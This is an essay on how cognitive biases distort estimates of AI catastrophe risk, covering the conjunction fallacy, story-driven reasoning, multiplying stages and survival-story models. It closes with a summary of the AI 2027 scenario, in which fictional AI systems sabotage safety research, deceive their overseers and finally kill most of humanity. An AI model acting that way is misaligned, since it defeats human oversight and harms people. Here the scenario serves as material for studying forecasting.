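Knowing the subject did not prevent the error. In a similar test, 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have them. The list included an unlikely symptom on its own and the same symptom paired with a typical one. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked the pair as more probable. Tversky and Kahneman later showed another 24 physicians that they had made the same mistake. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

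A detail can also make a story seem more probable by supplying a cause. In one problem, the police are investigating Mr P., an importer with an old conviction for smuggling. Some students ranked the possibility that he had killed one of his employees, while others ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of the students given no motive, 23% thought murder more likely than that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those given the motive. The version with the motive covers fewer cases, because he could also have killed for revenge or in self-defence.

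Another experiment tested the effect of removing the causal link. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. The error rate fell to 29% when the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G. So the students were probably responding to the connection between age and heart attacks, not just averaging a likely fact with an unlikely one.

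All this bears on the earlier complaint that storytellers prefer causes with intentions. A rebellious controller supplies a motive, or something close to one, and fits a character that people know from films. Tversky and Kahneman observed that the representativeness heuristic generally favours outcomes that make good stories. They also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome with one path of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. The series of small failures behind the blackout is only one of many such accidents that could happen, each improbable alone. (How to combine the probabilities of a scenario's steps is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

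People may have a reasonable motive for preferring detail. Tversky and Kahneman compared two inflation forecasts, 6% to 9% and 3% to 12%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one is more useful to anyone setting prices. A speaker who is unsure has to balance being right against being informative, and listeners may reward her for being specific. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this fully explained their results, because people also made the error when estimating numbers and placing bets.

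### What do people think "probable" means?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejected the conclusion that people reason badly. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that most of the supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory, and that researchers had ignored distinctions such as that between single cases and relative frequencies. On a strict frequentist view, the claim that Linda is a bank teller cannot be assigned a probability, because it concerns a single case.

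Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, added the objection that "probable" has several meanings. Dictionaries list "plausible" and "credible" among them, and it is reasonable to find "feminist bank teller" a more credible account of Linda than "bank teller". Listeners also assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Applying the conjunction rule doesn't require reading the description of Linda, so participants who assume the experimenter included it for a reason will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it useful.

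Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested how people understand the word "probability" by asking 18 students in Munich to explain it to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German. Fifteen of the 18 had broken the conjunction rule by judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Hertwig and Gigerenzer then described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule, and in a repetition only three of 23 did.

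Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for frequencies reduces the error. In a version of their heart-attack problem, the error rate was 65% when they asked for percentages and 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. They thought a definite number of people made it easier to see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to separate this explanation from their own, which was that the word "probability" itself causes much of the trouble. Only 16% of their students broke the rule when the question asked for frequencies but left out the number of women. The figure was 67% when the question mentioned the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller. These results favour Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, although each of their groups had only about 25 students.

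Researchers can avoid the word "probable" by asking people to bet, but this hasn't settled the dispute. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose appeared in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reported a suggestion that the students might have thought they were betting on the number of each colour, not the order. If so, those who chose the longer sequence were right, because two greens and four reds in six rolls have a probability of 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five.

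The objection about language is much stronger for Linda than for Poland. The forecasters in Istanbul chose a percentage from a numerical scale, which left less room to read "probability" as "credible". They also read no character sketch that would be pointless if "probability" had its mathematical meaning. Frequencies would be hard to use for Poland, however, because a researcher can ask how many of 200 women are bank tellers but has no 200 comparable cold wars to count. The frequency format does the most to prevent the error, but it is unnatural for the dangers that worry people most, such as human extinction, for the same reason.

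### A test that both sides designed

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig eventually ran a joint test, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published it as *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They disagreed about the word "and". Hertwig pointed out that "we invited friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who are not colleagues, so "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone who is a bank teller or a feminist. In one of his earlier experiments, 30% of the participants who judged such a phrase asked, unprompted, which meaning he intended. He expected people to obey the rule if the wording excluded the wider meaning. Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but did not think this explained the error.

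Each participant in the joint experiments saw either the bare category or a combination, and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to it. The experiments also varied how many other categories, such as high school teachers, each participant estimated at the same time.

| Category | With one other category | On its own | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
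| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

When the category stood alone, both of the clearer wordings eliminated the error. When the list included other categories, people still made the error with those wordings, so asking for frequencies does not always prevent it. Neither man had expected this pattern. The results also varied with the character. A second sketch, of a bohemian dropout called James, produced no error with one other category in the list but did with five.

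Hertwig and Kahneman agreed afterwards that comparison between categories makes the error more likely, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that comparison encourages people to picture a typical member of each group, while a question on its own encourages them to analyse the wording. Hertwig noticed that the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" was nearly the same with five other categories as with none, while the estimate for plain bank tellers had dropped by a third. On his reading, the list had not made the detailed category more attractive but had crowded out the bare one. (The comparison is rough, because those two experiments used students at different universities and only one asked them to rank the categories first.)

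Both explanations are reasons to be cautious about questionnaires that ask people to judge the probability of each catastrophe on a list. When a vague item such as "some other accident" appears beside vivid ones, people may give it a lower probability than if they were asked about it alone.

### Imagining an outcome

A story may raise an estimate simply because it makes people picture the outcome. The psychologist John Carroll tested this before the 1976 US presidential election and reported the results in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). He asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

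Carroll explained his result by the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed how this can produce conjunction errors even without a story. They asked some students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for "n", because words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

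Having to explain an outcome has a similar effect. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler's review of such experiments, proposed that explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely because the person has to treat a hypothesis as true for a while. She views the problem as if the hypothesis were true, interprets ambiguous facts in its favour and looks for more facts that support it. Afterwards, she may not fully return to her earlier view. If Koehler was right, someone who spends a week working out how an AI system could seize a power grid will end the week thinking it more likely, even if she found no new evidence. She may also have found a real weakness in the grid, but she can't tell from her increased confidence alone whether it came from that discovery or from the exercise itself.

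### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation" and measure it with a questionnaire about, for example, how vividly readers pictured the events and whether their minds wandered. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock introduced the questionnaire in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). In their best-known experiments, students read about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall while on leave from an institution. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more strongly with beliefs that the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and found fewer passages that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction did not prevent these effects.

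Green and Brock mostly compared readers who happened to be more or less absorbed. Someone who already feared psychiatric patients might find the story more gripping, in which case the belief would have caused the absorption. These results also aren't measures of probability. Whether patients should have less freedom is partly a question of values, so a reader could change her mind about it without changing her estimate of how many patients are violent.

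### Why stories outlast statistics

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the average effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% over a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%.

Their participants learned about three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew beforehand that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely. For one product they received a statistic, for example that four of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they received a story that included whether a single review was positive and six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. For the third they received no information. In one story, a diner called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter and vows never to return. Participants gave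 their estimates immediately and again a day later, and their chance of winning $30 depended on their accuracy.

Those two examples happen to support about the same estimate. A Bayesian who starts by treating every number of positive reviews as equally likely should, after seeing four positives out of 13, put the chance that another review is positive at (4 + 1)/(13 + 2), or one in three. After a single negative review, the chance is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), also one in three. Justin's complaints might justify a lower estimate, since other diners probably met the same waiter. The design allows for this by comparing each person's later estimate with their first. Nobody received new information overnight, so any change came from memory.

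A statistic's effect fades faster than a story's, so a story that moves an estimate less at first can have the larger effect later. For example, if a statistic initially moves someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12, then at the average rates of fading, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 8 points of the story's remain after a day.

Much of the fading was outright forgetting. In a working-paper version of the study, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) reported that people failed to recall the relevant information in 73% of cases with a statistic and 39% of cases with a story. Among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was good or bad, stories had almost no advantage. People seem to confuse statistics with one another because they look alike, but are unlikely to confuse Justin's sushi with a complaint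 about something else. Increasing the number of products from one to three to six widened the gap between stories and statistics, and making the stories more alike weakened their effect. People remembered a statistic better when they were asked to imagine a typical review as they received it, even though the review was made up.

A day is a short time, and estimates about restaurants are very different from estimates about extinction. But the mechanism should, if anything, be stronger for someone who reads dozens of similar-looking percentages about AI and one memorable account of a takeover. Her beliefs could drift towards the account even if she weighed everything sensibly at the time.

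### Treating an invented case like a remembered one

People also remember fictional events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the resulting error in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that people who discuss AI bring up films such as *The Terminator* as though they were historical cases. Few of them believe the film is true, but he claimed that they still reason from it as they would from a memory, asking how the next case might be similar or different.

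A remembered accident is evidence of how common such accidents are, because fewer people would remember one if they were rarer. A studio makes a film about a machine rebellion because it expects the film to sell, and it would probably have made the film whether or not machines were likely to rebel. Suppose a viewer puts the chance of a rebellion at 10% before seeing the film. If the film was equally likely to exist either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. But if she treats it like a report that is three times as likely to exist when the danger is real, her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and her estimate rises to 25%.

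A film-maker may still pass on what experts believe, but the plot adds no evidence about what is likely to happen, because the author can choose whether the heroes survive.

Yudkowsky offered an argument and examples but no experiment, and a recent study comes closer to testing the idea. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four imaginary companies. For each company, each participant saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a story that supported it. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was really about that company or a different one. If it was about a different company, they should have ignored it.

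Irrelevant recommendations moved estimates by about 1 percentage point on their own and by 4.2 points when they came with a story. The difference persisted when participants knew before reading the message that it was irrelevant. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared, which suggests that people retain the good or bad impression a story gives of a company more than the fact that they were told a story.

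Musolff and colleagues explain this in two stages. A story first brings to mind companies like the one described, which shifts a person's starting belief. She then updates that belief on the recommendation. When she learns that the recommendation is irrelevant, she can undo the update but not the earlier shift. Something similar could happen to a film-goer who knows that a film is invented. But learning that a recommendation is irrelevant differs from knowing that a story is fiction, and 4 points is a small effect. We don't yet know whether decades of films have a larger one. The study therefore supports Bostrom's assumption that fiction shapes people's sense of what is plausible, but does not establish it.

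### When probabilities cannot be had

So far the standard has been probability theory, and stories have mostly failed it. The strongest defence of reasoning by story rejects that standard for some decisions. In *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2022), Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett discuss choices under radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. They propose that people decide in such cases by using narratives in place of probabilities, and they describe four connected processes:

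1. **Explanation.** A person adopts a narrative that feels right as an account of the facts she has.
2. **Simulation.** She uses it to imagine what would happen if she took one course or another.
3. **Emotional evaluation.** Her feelings about the imagined futures lead her to approach one and avoid another.
4. **Communication.** She shares the narrative, which spreads through her social circle and helps people to act together.

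For example, an official might have to decide whether to license more grid controllers after the blackout. She has only one accident to go on, and vendors change their software every month. She decides that the accident resulted from a race between firms. She imagines next winter with two rushed systems instead of one, dreads it, and drafts a rule that both vendors must complete the same tests. She then persuades her colleagues to support the rule by describing the race. She never needs a number, and any number she produced might be invented. She also learns from the story what to change, which she could not learn from a bare estimate of 3%.

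The title of one commentary published alongside the theory, by Ben Newell and Aba Szollosi, asked whether it was a theory of everything or nothing. They argued that without an account of how people construct narratives, nobody can say when or why people will rely on them. The official could instead have told the accident as a rebellion and demanded a cut-off switch. The theory could explain either decision after the event, so it did not predict the one she made.

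It is also unclear whether she has avoided probabilities. Suppose that banning the controllers would cost £10 million a year and that a catastrophic blackout would cost £2 billion. On cost alone, a ban is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a blackout by more than 0.5 percentage points. She acts as though the reduction is below that threshold if she licenses the controllers and above it if she bans them, even if she never states a figure. A defender of the theory could reply that the £2 billion is as uncertain as the probability, and that nobody has a full list of the things that might go wrong. That reply is fair for some decisions, but it is weaker when partial records, such as those of near misses on other grids, would at least narrow the range.

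A larger problem is that the theory describes how people decide without showing that they decide well. It starts with a narrative that feels right, but the feminist bank teller also feels right and is the wrong answer. Conviction is not a reliable sign that a narrative is correct. In the experiments by Musolff and colleagues, people were more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although their estimates were less accurate.

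The conjunction rule does not depend on having numerical probabilities either. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that it holds in several alternative theories of uncertain belief, including some that replace a single probability with an upper and a lower one. An official who cannot say how probable a blackout is still knows that it is at least as likely as a blackout caused by a disobedient controller. If she can afford only one precaution, she has a reason to look first at those that would help whatever the cause, such as backup heating for people who would otherwise die in the cold.

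## Can a story be broken into steps to give a trustworthy probability?

A detailed story comes true only if all its parts do, so an analyst can check one by listing the steps it needs, giving each a probability and multiplying them. The result depends heavily on how she divides up the story and whether she allows for one step making another more likely.

### Eight steps at 5%

AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues whose darker ending has AI systems replacing humanity. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated its probability by treating it as a series of steps, each of which he thought unlikely. For example, engineers would have to make AI agents reliable, governments would have to make very particular choices, and people would have to give in without a fight. He supposed there were eight such steps, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered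 generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which Marcus called indistinguishable from zero.

He chose the 5% to illustrate the point and did not estimate the eight steps one by one. Other choices give very different answers:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
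| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The assumption of independence matters as much as the 5%. The correct rule for three steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given". Suppose there is a 5% chance that powerful AI is much easier to build and harder to control than most people think, and that in this case each step has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a chance of about 0.5%. Taken alone, every step still has a chance of about 5%, as Marcus assumed. But the chance of all eight is now about 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2%, which is more than 500 million times his answer. (By the conjunction rule, it could not be higher than 5%.) Dependence can also lower the answer. If an early accident frightened governments into acting, the later steps would become less likely.

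Marcus's figure is also the chance of one story happening on schedule. If a step arrives late, the danger may only be delayed, as Marcus acknowledged. He doubted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would arrive within three years, but he couldn't promise that it would not arrive within ten. So even if 4 in 100 billion were correct for this scenario, we would still know little about the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route.

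### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers on AI risk call this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". The page *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% per stage, he would have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, was 75%.

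Trump's eventual win is only weak evidence against the 2%, but the gap between 25% and 75% is more informative. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities from the beginning. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal says Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. But titotal also defends counting stages, because long campaigns do weed out outsiders, and a forecaster who ignored this would have overrated earlier candidates whose popularity soon faded, such as Herman Cain.

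Multiplying the probabilities is valid, so the fallacy must lie in the numbers or the list of steps. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose main complaint was that people fail to condition each step on the earlier ones. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities. Anyone who lists enough steps can therefore make almost anything look impossible, which will tempt motivated sceptics to list more.

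This can happen even with an ordinary commute. To get to work, a woman has to hear her alarm, catch her bus, find the lift working and so on. If she lists ten such steps and cautiously gives each a 90% chance, she will conclude she has a 35% chance of arriving. If she actually arrives 99 days out of 100, the steps must have an average chance of about 99.9%. Few people would write down a figure that high, and many would call it overconfident.

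Yudkowsky's worst example was a post in which Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, had looked for other routes and found only very unlikely ones, and had wanted cryonics to succeed. He granted that it is hard to assume the earlier steps have happened, because a person has to imagine several surprising events and then judge the next as if she had really seen them. He still thought estimating in steps was better than making a single guess. He said businesses use the method to predict what share of potential customers will buy, and that it works fairly well.

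Those businesses can usually count how many people passed each step last month. Nobody has similar records for the steps to an AI takeover, so Kaufman's comparison supports the method mainly for cases where the steps are familiar, even if the whole sequence is new.

Kaufman also admitted a different kind of mistake. His first version had so many categories of miscellaneous failure that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons".

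### Ten routes at 2%

That mistake is easy to repeat when estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If an analyst lists ten independent ways AI could cause one and gives each a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That total is alarming even though each 2% looks modest. If the true chance of each route were 0.1%, the total would be only about 1%. Even at 2% each, the total would be lower if the routes tended to happen together, and it would be 2% if all ten always did.

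Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a reason why people might give too much to each item in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

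P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose that for someone thinking about the electricity grid, "a large blackout next winter" has a support of 2 and "no large blackout" has a support of 8. She will put the chance of a blackout at 20%. A researcher then asks her about "a large blackout caused by a storm, a cyberattack or anything else". If each of the three causes has a support of 1.2, the total is 3.6 and her answer rises to 31%, although the new description covers the same blackouts. This is called the unpacking effect, and it can also lower her answer. If the researcher had instead described several kinds of uneventful winter and raised the support for "no large blackout" to 12, her answer would have fallen to 14%.

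In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others put the chances of cancer, a heart attack and any other natural cause at 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar excess in three imaginary medical cases, where participants' probabilities for a complete list of diagnoses added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger when the researchers spelled out what "other" could include.

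Random error might explain much of this without any special effect of wording. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) presents a model in which people estimate a probability by counting cases they remember, but have a small chance *d* of miscounting each one. Their average estimate for an event with a true probability of *p* is then (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. If *d* is 3%, the average estimate is 3.9% for an event with a 1% chance and 96.1% for one with a 99% chance. When an event is split into *n* separate parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole, on average, so longer lists produce larger errors. The model also fits the finding that when there are only two possibilities, such as rain or no rain, people's estimates add up to about 100% on average.

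A pull of 3 percentage points towards the middle looks harmless. But it can lead the same person to underestimate one disaster and overestimate another, depending on whether she has listed steps or routes:

| What she lists | True chance of each | Her estimate of each | True chance of disaster | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 99% | 96.1% | 90% | 67% |
| Ten independent routes, any of them sufficient | 1% | 3.9% | 10% | 33% |

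The sceptic who multiplies steps and the pessimist who adds up routes may therefore be making the same mistake.

But lists don't always raise estimates. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some sets of judgements added up to too little and others to too much. People who see each route's probability, not just its name, may even think the outcome less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* attributes this partly to a small proportion of people who give very low answers, and some participants in its six experiments did not realise what the total was. The effect shrank when the researchers helped people understand the numbers. An official who published the ten 2% figures without the combined 18% might accidentally reassure some readers.

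The 2% may depend on how someone asks the question. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking them to give their estimate as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, although the examples gave people no new information about extinction.

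### Listing the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question round. They asked how humanity might survive the development of AI over the next few thousand years, and counted near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They described four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
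- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues compared these to four coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next, and it is destroyed only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They worked this out for several imaginary people:

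| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%, because each survival story faces serious obstacles and nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% has to be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the chance of destruction below 5%.

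Cappelen and colleagues multiply probabilities as Marcus did, since destruction here is a story with four steps, each the failure of one survival story. Marcus multiplied the steps of one disaster, which counted every other disaster as safety, whereas this method counts any other way of surviving as destruction. Both methods misclassify these outcomes even if nobody has thought of them yet.

Leonard Dung made this the main point of a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He described a future with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. There is no plateau in this future, and the systems are not aligned. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as oversight, but the people in Dung's example may have no control over the systems. An analyst who thinks of oversight as monitoring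 and off switches will probably leave this future out of her estimate, even if the category officially includes it. Dung didn't think an extra category for "every other way to survive" would help, because nobody can estimate the chance of futures they have not imagined.

The omission could easily change the estimate. If the moderate optimist added one more survival story and gave it the usual 50%, her estimate of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%, below the figure Cappelen and colleagues defend. With ten stories in total, it would be 0.1%. Adding survival stories to lower the estimate is as open to abuse as adding stages to Trump's campaign to lower his chances.

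Dung recommended using both methods. Lists of ways to survive tend to give an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, because they leave out some ways to survive. Lists of ways to be destroyed tend to give a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful, but the bounds account only for missing stories. The strong optimist's 0.01% is an upper bound only if none of her 90% figures is too high.

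### The most alarming of many estimates

Someone who worries about several dangers will usually pay most attention to the one with the highest estimate. This introduces an error even when her estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this error the optimizer's curse.

Suppose an analyst studies five speculative dangers, each with a true chance of 1%. The evidence is poor, so each of her estimates is equally likely to be 0%, 1% or 2%. Each estimate is right on average, but the chance that at least one of the five is 2% is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, so the danger at the top of her list will usually look twice as likely as it is. She also studies a well-understood danger and correctly estimates its chance at 1.5%. It is the most likely of the six, but she will rank a speculative danger above it 87% of the time, because only her estimates of the poorly understood dangers can have large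 errors.

She could correct for this by moving each estimate towards the typical value for dangers of that kind, and moving the least certain ones furthest. For restaurants or medical treatments, she could learn the typical value from past cases. For existential risks, she would have to guess both the typical value and the size of her own errors, and people disagree enormously about both. The curse is therefore a reason to lower her highest estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much.

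The curse may also affect journalists and readers. If fifty researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and newspapers quote the highest figure, that figure is probably too high, even if the researcher was careful. An official who picks the most reassuring of the fifty estimates will probably pick one that is too low.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no such correction can make these estimates good enough to guide public policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a well-tested theory like the one astronomers use for asteroids. The forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

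Judgements of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and financial incentives to persuade each other.

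We can't tell whom to trust about rare events from a good record on other events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never states a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two would give different forecasts for only about one event in a hundred, and each difference would barely change a Brier score, so an observer would need around a trillion forecasts to tell from their scores which forecaster was better.

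They also suspected that the published figures are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field that studies its dangers. They argued that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommended policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

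The best answer came from a reader of the essay, who commented that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it is no better supported by similar past cases. The reader suggested that governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk were high.

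An official can act on this without trusting any single number. Suppose that credible estimates of the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion run from 0.1% to 10%, and that each of three policies would halve it:

| Cost of the policy | Worthwhile if the chance is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02% | Adopt it on any of the estimates |
| $50 billion | 1% | Depends on which estimate is right |
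| $1 trillion | 20% | Reject it on any of the estimates |

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest for the policy in the middle. They could also object that the true chance may lie outside the range, since they think even the superforecasters' estimates may be much too high. But an official who refuses to use a number still has to decide on policies such as the ban on grid controllers.

The table's assumption that each policy would halve the danger may be the hardest to justify. Another reader of the essay noted that astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

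Breaking the story into steps is more useful for this question than for estimating the total. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, raising the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 75% halves the chance of destruction, whether that chance started at 0.2% or 40%, as long as the other three figures stay the same. The official still needs good evidence about oversight, and she needs some idea of the total to know how much halving it is worth. But she can compare two ways of improving oversight without first estimating how likely AI research is to stall.

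## How has AI 2027 held up, as a story and as a forecast?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems might develop from clumsy assistants into rulers of the world. The stated goal was predictive accuracy. Almost every chapter has a date, so the scenario is easier to check than most stories about AI catastrophe, which have no dates. It came out in April 2025, and readers can already compare its first year and a half with what happened.

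### The plot and its authors

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He worked with Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a long-running forecasting competition; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts, and they credited him with the fun parts.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China pools its AI companies in a state-led effort, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. During 2027, AI systems take over coding and then all AI research, and eventually surpass people at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research,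 and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

In the race ending, the AI systems build successors that share their own goals, and people hand over more and more control because the systems are capable. American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace deal, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and this happens to work. The plot combines two familiar stories, the race and the creation that turns on its maker. The vote also gives the plot a turning point, which gradual dangers lack.

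Five supplements give the team's reasoning about computing power, security, the goals of AI systems, the date of full coding automation, and how fast AI would improve after that. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They said they had not aimed for any particular ending when they wrote the first one, and that they wrote the hopeful one afterwards from roughly the same starting point. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled that they had also tried to write a happy ending in which humanity had much longer to make AI safe, but could not make the politics believable.

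### Why the likeliest path is faster than the median

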